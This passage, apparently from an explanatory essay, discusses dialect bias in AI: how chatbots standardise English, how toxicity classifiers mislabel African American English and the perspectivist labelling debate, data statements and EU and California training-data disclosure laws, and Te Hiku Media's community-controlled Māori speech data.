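Many users also ask for standard prose because it helps them. More than 80% of indexed scientific journals publish in English, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, and researchers who learned it as a second language are at a serious disadvantage when writing papers and answering reviewers. A model that fixes their grammar may do more for their careers than one that preserves their regional expressions. Smith and colleagues themselves cite a study in which AAE speakers preferred chatbots that wrote in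 mainstream English. They also disclose using Google's Gemini to help with the grammar and fluency of their article.

Smith and colleagues reply that standardisation has never benefited everyone equally and has often stigmatised people who speak differently. They also argue that AI reduces the need for standardisation. If a model can translate between varieties, the Indian manager can write "prepone" and the Texan can read "move forward", without either having to change. Navneet and colleagues propose a "keep my phrasing" option that is on by default.

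The translation argument is promising, but it works only if the reader also uses a model, and a job applicant can't make an employer use one. A user's preference for the standard may also be a response to prejudice. Someone who has lost work because of their English has good reason to ask for SAE, and a chatbot that refused would only add to the harm. That justifies giving users standard prose when they request it, but it doesn't show that they would want it if employers were fairer.

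The argument from intelligibility also justifies fewer changes than its defenders need. It supports replacing "prepone" for an international audience. It gives no reason to replace "kindly" with "please", or to Americanize British spelling, which readers on both sides of the Atlantic understand. A model asked only to fix unclear sentences could leave both alone.

Chatbots also don't quite write the standard English of schools and publishers, as their frequent use of "delves" showed. Standard English gets much of its authority from anonymity, the impression that it comes from nobody in particular. A chatbot's version loses some of that authority once readers recognise it. A researcher in Lagos who asks a chatbot for standard English may then receive prose that an editor in London rejects as machine-written.

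## Who decides what is offensive: labelling tweets in African American English

On social media, programs often make the first judgement about whether a post is offensive. These programs, called toxicity classifiers, score posts for how abusive or hateful they seem, so that platforms can hide the worst or pass them to a moderator. One of the best known is Perspective API, made by Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. Developers of language models use it too. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 29 research papers that used it to remove toxic text from training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but other classifiers rely on the same kind of human labels.

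### How a classifier learns from labels

Developers collect posts and pay several annotators, usually crowd workers, to label each one "offensive" or "not offensive". They normally keep the label most annotators chose. They then train a program to predict that label from the text. If *p* is the probability the program gives to "offensive", the penalty is −log *p* for a post labelled "offensive" and −log(1 − *p*) for any other post, as in pretraining. The program learns which words tend to appear in posts with each label.

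Developers usually test the program on more labels from the same annotators. If the annotators misread a kind of tweet, the program learns to misread it too, and the test counts those errors as correct.

Majority voting makes this worse when the annotators who understand AAE are outnumbered. Suppose one annotator in five understands AAE and the others tend to misread it. If three annotators chosen at random label each tweet, those who understand AAE will be in the majority for about 10% of tweets. With five annotators, the figure falls to about 6%. Developers add annotators to make labels more reliable, but here the extra annotators would mostly repeat the mistake.

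### Tweets in AAE and the label "offensive"

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues looked for this problem in two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the program that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely annotators were to have labelled it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

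These correlations don't show that the annotators were wrong. The tweets in the first collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets may have been ruder than most. Sap and colleagues checked whether a single word was responsible, and almost all the correlations remained after they removed any one word. The exception was the label "hateful" in the second collection. Its correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they excluded tweets containing a reclaimed form of a racial slur, which many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility.

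The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier marked as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. The second classifier marked 26% and 4.5% as "abusive" when annotators had not. These errors were in addition to any bias in the annotators' labels.

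The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned ones (87.5%). Its accuracy and false-alarm rate for AAE can both be right only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the AAE tweets offensive, which left few inoffensive tweets for the classifier to flag wrongly. A developer who compared only accuracy would have thought the classifier worked better for AAE.

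The dialect program's weaknesses don't explain the whole pattern. On a separate set of tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, the first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to call Black authors' tweets offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a bias against AAE in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Better labels might not remove the bias entirely. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a classifier can learn a false link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels. This could occur if most of the AAE in its training data happened to be abusive.

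### What happened when annotators knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether context would change the labels. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five ratings of each from three separate groups of workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race.

| AAE tweets rated "yes" | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
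|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Workers were far more likely to think a tweet could offend somebody than to find it offensive themselves, so the wording of the question mattered at least as much as the context.

The experiment doesn't isolate knowledge of the dialect. The instructions for both informed groups explained that certain expressions, including the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Workers who changed their ratings may have been following that hint, or trying not to seem prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. But the hint was also accurate. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95%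 and the second 6%.

### Annotators' beliefs

A second team led by Maarten Sap asked what kind of annotator finds a post offensive. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. In the paper's second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post.

The strongest results were for posts that disparaged Black people. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, which means these beliefs were associated with about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Annotators who thought hate speech was harmful rated the posts as more offensive, with a correlation of 0.45.

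The effects were much smaller for AAE, although people often cite the two findings together. In the first study, racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating AAE posts as racist, and no belief significantly predicted rating them as offensive. In the second, where the posts could also contain swearing and slurs, conservatives rated AAE as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

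The researchers had expected white annotators to rate AAE more harshly than Black annotators, but found no significant difference in either study. They had also expected harsher ratings from people who believe in one correct way of using English, which is close to standard language ideology, but that belief didn't significantly predict ratings of AAE. The first study had only five AAE posts and about 80 Black annotators, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, these results give little reason to think that hiring more Black annotators would fix the labels on its own.

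### Perspectivism

Many critics would stop reducing annotators' labels to one. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) call this approach data perspectivism and distinguish two versions. Weak perspectivists collect many opinions but still combine them into a single label, while strong perspectivists keep every label when training and testing the model.

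An invented example shows what each method preserves. Ten annotators label three tweets. Five of them know AAE well and five don't.

| Tweet | "Offensive": don't know AAE | "Offensive": know AAE | Majority label | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw his ass yesterday" | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Offensive | 60% |
| A crude joke about a football team | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Offensive | 60% |
| A threat to a neighbour | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Offensive | 100% |

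A model trained on the majority labels has the same target for all three tweets, a probability of 1, so it learns to treat "his ass" and a threat as equally strong signs of offence.

A model trained on the full distribution has a different penalty for the first tweet:

−[0.6 log *p* + 0.4 log(1 − *p*)]

This is lowest when *p* is 0.6, so the model learns that the first tweet divides people and the threat doesn't. But the first tweet and the football joke have the same target, even though people disagree about them for different reasons.

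A model that also receives the annotator's group can learn separate predictions for the first tweet: 100% of readers who don't know AAE will object, and 20% of those who do. Its developers can then weight these predictions by audience. The expected share of readers who object is 84% if 80% of them don't know AAE (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 36% if 80% do.

Perspectivists disagree about how far to take their approach. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) restricts the strong version to evaluative questions and accepts that factual ones have correct answers. Basile and colleagues extend the approach to medicine, where pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides can agree only slightly more often than chance. The pathologists' disagreement is worth recording, but a patient has good reason to want to know which of them is right.

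### Can models predict who will disagree?

The approach is most useful if a model can predict disagreement about posts that nobody has labelled. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, Learning with Disagreements, in which 15 teams tried to do this. An earlier round, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), focused on subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language. The 2025 round covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, so it is only indirect evidence about offensiveness.

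Teams had to predict either the distribution of labels or each annotator's own answer. On irony, where 506 people had labelled posts in nine languages, the best system got 71% of individual answers right. Always guessing the most common answer got 68%, and no other team did significantly better. Systems did far better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, with errors of 12%, compared with 34.5% for the same kind of guess. But that task had only four annotators, who had also written explanations that the systems could use.

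The winning team found that examples of an annotator's past labels helped a great deal, but demographic details hardly helped. Another team did get better results by using annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether the systems could predict the labels of new annotators.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tested how well language models predict annotators' judgements of offensiveness on three datasets. When they told the models an annotator's demographic details, accuracy on individual judgements stayed at about 59%. Predictions for all annotators combined improved more, with the average squared error falling from 0.191 to 0.128 when the models also reasoned about those details.

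Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing each judgement into a general view of the post, a shift associated with the annotator's background, and a remainder specific to that person. If the remainders are independent and each has variance σ², their average over *n* people has variance σ²/*n*. With 30 people, the variance falls to a thirtieth and the small shifts become detectable. Some of the improvement could instead come from averaging more varied answers. A model given only the post may predict the same yes or no for everyone, while one that also has information about each annotator varies its answers, and the average of varied answers is less extreme even if the variation is partly guesswork.

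The people perspectivists most want to represent are also the hardest to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 collections and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement added 0.025 to the squared error, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. The number of labels a person contributed made no significant difference. This doesn't make majority voting better for dissenters, because the majority label is by definition different from theirs whenever they dissent.

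### When disagreement is a mistake

Annotators get tired, misread instructions and click at random. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites a finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If a person answers the same question differently a week later, it would be odd to preserve both answers as perspectives.

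Perspectivists can reply that errors should be identified, not assumed whenever an annotator is outvoted. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators explain their labels for 500 items and then judge whether each explanation supported its label. A label without a valid explanation counted as an error, but two conflicting labels could both be accepted if each had one. GPT-4, the best automatic method, was worse than people at distinguishing errors from valid disagreement.

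In the case of AAE, this objection counts more against the majority than the minority. An annotator who labels "I saw his ass yesterday" offensive because it insults the man has misunderstood the sentence, much as the testers in Ann Arbor misunderstood why a child heard "pin" and "pen" alike. Treating that label as a valid perspective is too generous. An annotator who understands the sentence and still finds it too coarse does disagree. Asking annotators to explain their labels could separate misreadings from disagreements, but only if some of the people checking the explanations know the dialect. Otherwise annotators might approve one another's misreadings.

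### When groups don't share a view

Demographic labels do not predict well what a particular person will find offensive. In Wang and colleagues' data, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same post. People from the same group agreed with each other at most 3.1 percentage points more often than people from different groups. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed two collections in full and found no characteristic with a clear effect of its own after allowing for differences in how strict annotators were. The wording of the posts mattered much more. A model that predicts "the Black view" of a tweet may therefore be predicting a stereotype.

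One reply is that small average effects can hide larger ones on particular posts. Maurer and colleagues found that hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that effects seem strongest when the content concerns the annotator's own identity, as when LGBTQ people read homophobic posts. Most posts in a general collection don't concern a given annotator's identity, so they lower the average effect.

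Developers can also choose groups that fit the question or use people's past labels instead. The worked example divided annotators by knowledge of AAE because a white person who grew up with the dialect may understand the tweet better than a Black person who didn't. A developer could test that knowledge with a few sentences. But perspectivism then loses much of its original appeal, because a demographically balanced panel no longer guarantees that the relevant views are included.

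### When the system has to decide

A platform has to either remove a whole tweet or leave it up. Similarly, a developer filtering a training corpus has to keep or discard each page, as the users of word blocklists did.

Perspectivists mostly accept this but want the decision to come later. With the full distribution, a platform could remove posts that nearly everyone finds offensive and send divided cases to a moderator. Xu and Jurgens describe a system called Jury Learning, which predicts individual annotators' votes and lets the developer choose the jury's make-up. For tweets in AAE, the jury could be mostly people who know the dialect.

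This moves the value judgement to whoever picks the jury and the threshold. Outsiders can see and dispute those choices, whereas in a majority vote they are made by default. The approach also needs more labels and computing, and Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that developers have to weigh this against fairness and annotators' working conditions. For a small website, a few annotators who know the dialect may be a better use of the money than a model of everyone's opinions.

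### Fairness without a single correct label

Sap and colleagues showed unfairness by comparing false alarm rates, which were 46% for AAE and 9% for the comparison group. A false alarm is a mistake only if the tweet has a correct label, so anyone who rejects the idea of correct labels also loses the measure that exposed the problem. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness tests in this field measure gaps between groups without defining which outcome would be fair.

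Requiring a classifier to flag both dialects at the same rate would avoid the need for labels. It would be fair only if abuse were equally common in both, which Sap and colleagues assumed for the average tweet but did not test. Requiring a model to predict every group's opinions equally well is also reasonable, but a platform could meet that standard and still act on only one group's opinions.

Paired sentences give a firmer test. If speakers of AAE confirm that two sentences mean the same thing, a classifier should score them about equally. "I saw his ass yesterday" is more casual than "I saw him yesterday", which might justify a small difference in score, but not the 89-point difference between them.

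Developers can also keep counting false alarms if they say whose judgement defines one. For a tweet in AAE, the obvious choice is people who understand the dialect, just as a court would ask a Spanish speaker to translate a Spanish letter. Some of these readers will object to language that others enjoy. A platform could report its false alarms separately for each group of readers, but it would still have to tell the people whose posts it removes which group's judgement it followed.

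## Data statements and disclosure laws: transparency in place of objectivity

Some critics want developers to disclose information about all the text they use. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), the linguist Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, who studies how human values enter the design of technology, proposed that every collection of language data should come with a data statement. This is a structured description of whose language the collection contains, who labelled it and why someone chose it. They argue that language data will always include the biases of the people who produced it. Developers therefore can't offer a neutral dataset, but they can describe the one they have so that other people can judge whether it suits their purpose.

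Clinical trial reports similarly describe the patients who took part, which helps a doctor decide whether the results apply to a particular patient.

Bender and Friedman illustrate the benefit of data statements with an invented hospital system that scans Twitter for signs of infectious disease. It works well in the American Midwest, so a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. Doctors there start ordering unnecessary tests. The developers find that the component for recognising English had been trained on edited American and British text and was discarding most of the tweets from Abuja. If that component had come with a data statement, the hospital would have known about the problem before installing the system. Real language filters make similar mistakes with English pages from East Asia.

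### A data statement for 19,000 tweets

Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for a collection of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, with help from Zeerak Waseem, one of the collection's creators. The table summarizes the statement.

| Field | What it should cover | The hate speech tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts, and why | Tweets containing contentious terms, and the timelines of some people who used those terms often, collected to study the detection of hate speech |
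| Language variety | A standard language code and a description in prose | English, including mainstream Australian and American English; other varieties unknown |
| Speakers | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social class, number of people, any disordered speech | More than 1,500 accounts, probably mostly white adults; gender and class unknown |
| Annotators | Similar details, and relevant training | 1,065 crowd workers, known only by country; 16 experts in feminism, of whom 13 were women |
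| Speech situation | Time, place, medium, spontaneity, intended audience | Informal writing from 2013 to 2015; about 23% of tweets reacted to one Australian television show |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | Racist tweets mostly about Islam; sexist tweets mostly about the show, or by people denying that they were sexist |

The full scheme also has fields for recording quality, for any source datasets and for anything else of relevance. Papers that use a dataset should include a summary of 60 to 100 words. One for this collection could read:

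> The dataset, collected to study hate speech, contains about 19,000 English tweets from 2013 to 2015, found by searching for contentious terms. The tweets include mainstream Australian and American English, but any other varieties are unknown. The writers were probably mostly white adults. The labels come from 1,065 crowd workers and 16 experts in feminism, and nearly all the experts are native speakers of Danish. Much of the sexist material concerns one Australian television show, and the racist material mostly concerns Islam.

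Only one of the 16 experts gave English as a native language, and none gave their ethnicity as Black. A company that wanted to moderate tweets in AAE would have good reason to look for other labels. It could also guess that a classifier trained on this collection would recognise abuse of Australian television contestants better than abuse of Black Americans.

Bender and Friedman estimate that a data statement takes two or three hours to write once the information is available. Gathering the information can take much longer.

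McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, expanded the scheme to 17 parts, including preprocessing, limitations and maintenance. They want developers to draft the statement before collecting any text, while it can still affect what they collect. They also want statements to use "Standardized American English" instead of "American English", so that the standard appears as one variety among several. The expanded scheme also records annotators' proficiency in the language they are labelling. This is useful because, in the studies of offensive language, demographic details alone did little to predict how a person would label a post.

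Datasheets for datasets, also proposed in 2018, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, cover every kind of data, including images, so their questions are more general than a data statement's questions about dialects and speakers.

A data statement can't be perfectly neutral either, because somebody has to choose the categories. The language field requires an international code, and the code for one Istrian language is registered under "Istro-Romanian", a name that outsiders use and its speakers don't. McMillan-Major and Bender advise authors to respect how a community wants its language to be known. Someone writing a data statement could follow that advice in the prose description, but the code would stay the same.

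### Harmful to whom?

A description of a dataset doesn't explain what is wrong with it. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Su Lin Blodgett and three colleagues made a similar complaint about research on bias. They reviewed 146 papers and found that the motivations were often vague and inconsistent, with little explanation of why the behaviour described as bias was bad. They asked researchers to state what is harmful, in what way and to whom, and to start from what other disciplines know about language and social hierarchy, using African American English (AAE) as their main example.

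The study of school newspapers shows why this request is reasonable. A low score from a quality filter for a rural school's newspaper doesn't hurt anyone by itself. The harm might be a model that misunderstands rural teenagers or one that treats their way of writing as inferior, and a researcher would need different evidence for each.

The demand would be too strict if it stopped people from publishing a measurement until they had identified who was harmed, since some harms are discovered only after someone notices a gap. But it does show what a data statement leaves out. The statement identifies whose language went into a system, but the developer still has to explain who will use the system or be judged by it, and what happens to them when it fails.

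### What the EU and California require

Governments now require some disclosure of training data, mostly for other reasons. The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and people whose personal data may have been used. But the notice also says that companies building products on a model could use the summary to assess how diverse the data is and to protect linguistic and cultural diversity, which is close to Bender and Friedman's purpose.

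California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Before developers release a generative AI system to Californians, they must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers 12 topics. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law has no penalties of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

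| What a sociolinguist would ask | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Which texts? | Names of large public datasets; the top 10% of scraped web domains, ranked by amount of content | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Why these texts? | The purpose of the web crawlers | How the data serves the system's purpose |
| How much from each source? | Not required; total size of each type of data, in one of three very broad ranges | Number of data points; ranges allowed |
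| Which language varieties? | Only as part of the data's "general characteristics" | Not among the 12 topics |
| Who wrote or spoke? | Only as part of the data's "general characteristics" | Only whether the data includes personal information |
| Who labelled or rated it? | Summary covers post-training data, but the notice doesn't mention raters' backgrounds | Not among the 12 topics |
| When, and in what situation? | Period of web collection | Dates of collection and first use |
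| What genres and topics? | Types of content scraped | Kinds of data |
| What did filters remove? | Measures on copyright and illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data |
| Is any of it synthetic? | Yes, with details of the model that produced it | Whether the developer used synthetic data |

Neither law specifically requires developers to say which dialects their data includes. In the EU, they can also limit their description of the data's "general characteristics" to what is relevant and practicable to find out. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that AB 2013 focuses on the sources and technical characteristics of the data and doesn't require any reporting on bias.

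The EU's list of web domains looks like the most informative item in either law. If other web collections are nearly as concentrated as the Reddit-linked pages used for GPT-3's filter, the top 10% of domains will account for most of the text. But a small community's website will usually fall outside that 10%, and large domains such as Reddit's contain many varieties of English. Developers also don't have to give the exact mix of sources. A summary could list a Nigerian newspaper beside the New York Times without showing that the model was trained on a hundred times as much text from one as from the other.

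California's rule on data cleaning may reveal more about quality filters than the EU's does. The EU's section on data processing covers copyright and illegal content, so a developer needn't mention a filter that removed most of the AAE. California requires developers to state whether and why they cleaned the data. But "we removed low-quality pages" might satisfy this requirement without telling readers whose pages were removed.

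### Who has complied?

Early compliance in the EU was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found five summaries published by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of those companies had released updated models since the duty to publish summaries began in August 2025. Models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

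Companies had little to fear at the time, because the EU couldn't impose fines until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining those powers. The office has to divide its attention between training summaries and more urgent matters. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

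OpenAI has published a summary for California of the data used for its systems. According to Popular AI, the company groups the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018.

These headings give rough answers to the table's questions about sources, dates and synthetic text, but none of them identifies a language variety or a group of writers. "Human trainers" comes closest, but the phrase would cover both a crowd worker in Nairobi and a lawyer in Boston. Someone trying to settle the argument over "delve" would need to know where the trainers lived and how much of the rating each group did. Because the headings apply to OpenAI's systems in general, they also don't show whether one model learned from different people than another.

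### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the company behind Grok and Grokipedia, sued California in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, writing that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November and hadn't ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and xAI has published its own summary, with headings about as broad as OpenAI's.

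According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry that a ruling for xAI could undo other AI transparency laws, including future ones. LawAI says that xAI's reasoning would also call into question disclosure rules in finance and other industries.

California tells the court that the summaries help people compare AI systems and see where biases might come from. This argument would be more convincing if the 12 topics included whose language a system was trained on. As the law stands, a Nigerian customer can't use a summary to find out whether a chatbot was trained on much Nigerian English.

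The company's fear of helping its rivals is plausible for a detailed list of sources, since a competitor could collect the same data. But a rival would gain little from the information in a data statement, such as that most of a model's raters were American or that its filter removed AAE at a high rate. Lawmakers could therefore require more of what sociolinguists want without exposing much of what companies most want to protect.

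### When nobody knows who wrote the text

Web pages rarely come with information about their authors, which is the most obvious practical objection to data statements. Bender and Friedman accept this and tell developers to state what they don't know. For Google's C4 corpus, the field for speakers would mostly read "unknown". The curation field would be far more useful, because developers could use it to warn readers that pages containing any word on a forbidden list were removed.

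McMillan-Major and Bender suggest filling gaps with surveys of larger populations, such as Wikipedia's editors, rather than with software that guesses people's characteristics from their names. Automated guesses can go wrong, as when the dialect program mistook lists of rap artists' names for AAE. But surveys help only with sources that someone has surveyed, and nobody has surveyed everyone who writes on the web. *AboutMe* offers another partial solution by using website owners' descriptions of themselves, though people who write such descriptions may not be typical.

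Collecting better information can also threaten people's privacy. The statement for the hate speech tweets gives the ethnicities, native languages and social classes of 16 people. Only one is a native speaker of Arabic and Danish, and an acquaintance could probably identify that person. People who label hate speech have good reason to stay anonymous to those who wrote it. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend describing a dataset as a whole, and using ranges when a group is small. This protects people but makes the statement less informative about small communities, which are the ones whose language is most likely to be unfamiliar to developers.

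Both problems are less serious when developers commission the data, because they can ask raters for their language background and for permission to publish a summary of it. A company that can't determine who wrote a billion web pages can still find out whether the people it pays to judge "clear" English speak any variety other than the standard.

### When disclosure tells readers nothing

Developers can complete every field in a disclosure form and still tell the public very little. Blankvoort and colleagues designed 242 checks for an EU summary to address this risk, covering criteria such as whether its information is clear, complete and correct. Outsiders can usually judge whether a summary is clear, but they need access to the data to check whether its list of sources is complete.

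A copyright case against Meta illustrates how hard it can be to check whether a disclosure is complete. Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, that it used to train its AI. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge said the likelihood of there being only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The plaintiffs could take their doubts to a judge, but most readers of a public summary have no comparable way to test it. The EU's AI Office has, however, launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

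Researchers can learn much more from the data itself. Because C4 was public, Dodge and colleagues could estimate how much AAE its word list had removed, and other researchers could test that estimate. Neither study would have been possible with only a summary of the sources. Full access raises privacy and copyright problems, but a regulator could examine a sample in confidence or require developers to publish the results of tests like Dodge's.

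### Does documentation change what people do?

Bender and Friedman acknowledged that they couldn't demonstrate the effects of data statements in advance, so they relied partly on invented scenarios. They gave one real example of documentation helping. A program that judged whether reviews were positive kept underrating Mexican restaurants. Knowing that part of it had learned from general web text helped a researcher trace the problem to the word "Mexican" often appearing near negative words.

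There is also some experimental evidence that datasheets help. Karen Boyd observed engineers working with a flawed dataset and reported the result in the title of her 2021 article, *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. But an engineer who notices a problem may not have the time or authority to fix it.

Voluntary documentation is also patchy. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 model cards, the pages that describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 44.2% of models had one, and the cards varied widely in structure and content. In the same analysis, adding detailed cards to 42 models was moderately associated with more downloads. This suggests that users notice documentation, though more downloads don't show that people use the models more carefully.

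Making documentation compulsory could have unwanted effects. In another of Bender and Friedman's hypothetical scenarios, a professional association begins requiring data statements in research papers. Reviewers reject work from regions where researchers have less experience writing them, while other researchers reuse old datasets because they can copy the existing statements. The field ends up with fewer and less varied new datasets. The incentive to copy is plausible. Bender and Friedman recommend mentoring for newcomers, and wide voluntary use before anyone sets a standard.

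None of this evidence shows that documentation has made a model treat speakers of a stigmatised dialect better. It does suggest that documentation helps people who are already looking for a problem, and that benefit is worth a few hours of a developer's time.

### Information without power

The objection that follows most directly from Blodgett and colleagues' argument is that disclosure does not change who has power. If a company reports that its filter removes most AAE, AAE speakers will learn this but still can't make the company change the filter.

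Defenders can reply that people need information to use what power they have. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes its legal brief supporting transparency, argues that disclosure laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. A hospital could refuse to buy a system trained only on American English, and voters could demand stricter rules.

The reply works best for people who have a choice. A hospital can buy another system, but a job applicant can't choose the software that scores the interview. The EU's summary likewise helps people who already have a legal claim. An author can use it as evidence of copyright infringement, and a person whose data was scraped can invoke data protection law. Speakers of a dialect have no corresponding right to have their language included or treated fairly, unless they can show that the result is unlawful discrimination.

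In *Societal Impacts of Language Technology*, Bender (2024) told doctoral students that data statements are "not a panacea", and that people whose language developers collect should also be asked for consent and given control, compensation and credit. A disclosure law can support a claim for payment or credit by making a company reveal whose work it used. It does much less for control, because a community that learns its recordings are in a corpus may still have no right to have them removed.

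## Māori speech data: community control compared with representative sampling

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, kept control of its community's recordings by building its own language technology. The region's tribes set up the station more than thirty years ago to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language, which the government had suppressed for decades. About 71,000 people, 1.5% of the country's population, now speak it fluently. The station's archive includes interviews with elders, which staff wanted to transcribe so that more people could use them.

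### How Te Hiku gathered its recordings

A speech recognition program learns from recordings paired with transcripts. Te Hiku began with elders but needed far more speech than they could provide, its chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, explains in NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The station then asked the public to read phrases aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings totalling 310 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). Te Hiku promised to act as guardian of the recordings and told contributors "you still own your audio". Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought only a Māori organisation could have done it.

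Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They add up the words that the program gets wrong (*S*), leaves out (*D*) and wrongly inserts (*I*), then divide by the number of words the speaker said (*N*):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The team also switched to a newer model design, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the extra data. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article, gives the system's accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

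The error rates come from a test that Te Hiku made because it distrusted the existing ones. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, explains why. The Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used test, consists of sentences translated from Wikipedia and apparently read by only four people. The translator used *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy, for heavy traffic. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers, most of them recorded in interviews and conversations. Its most important part uses speech from four people born before 1930, who learned Māori in homes with little influence from English.

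As Te Hiku's model improved on those older voices, it got worse on FLEURS. It also did slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed speech, which the team considered acceptable. Te Hiku chose whose Māori should count as the best, on grounds close to what Woolard calls authenticity. It states this choice openly, which makes it easier to dispute. But it doesn't publish the test, so outsiders can't check the error rates.

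### What the guardianship licence allows

Te Hiku refused to give its data to an American translation company, according to the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. In the MIT Technology Review article, Mahelona calls data "the last frontier of colonization".

The station also declined to make its tools freely available to everyone. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* explains that most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data, so opening them would mainly help outsiders.

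*Kaitiakitanga* means roughly guardianship. The licence covers an online service that lets other people's software use Te Hiku's language tools. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists what users may not do with it:

- conduct surveillance or track people
- build Māori corpora or mine Māori data
- do anything else that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty, the claim that Māori should govern data about themselves and their language

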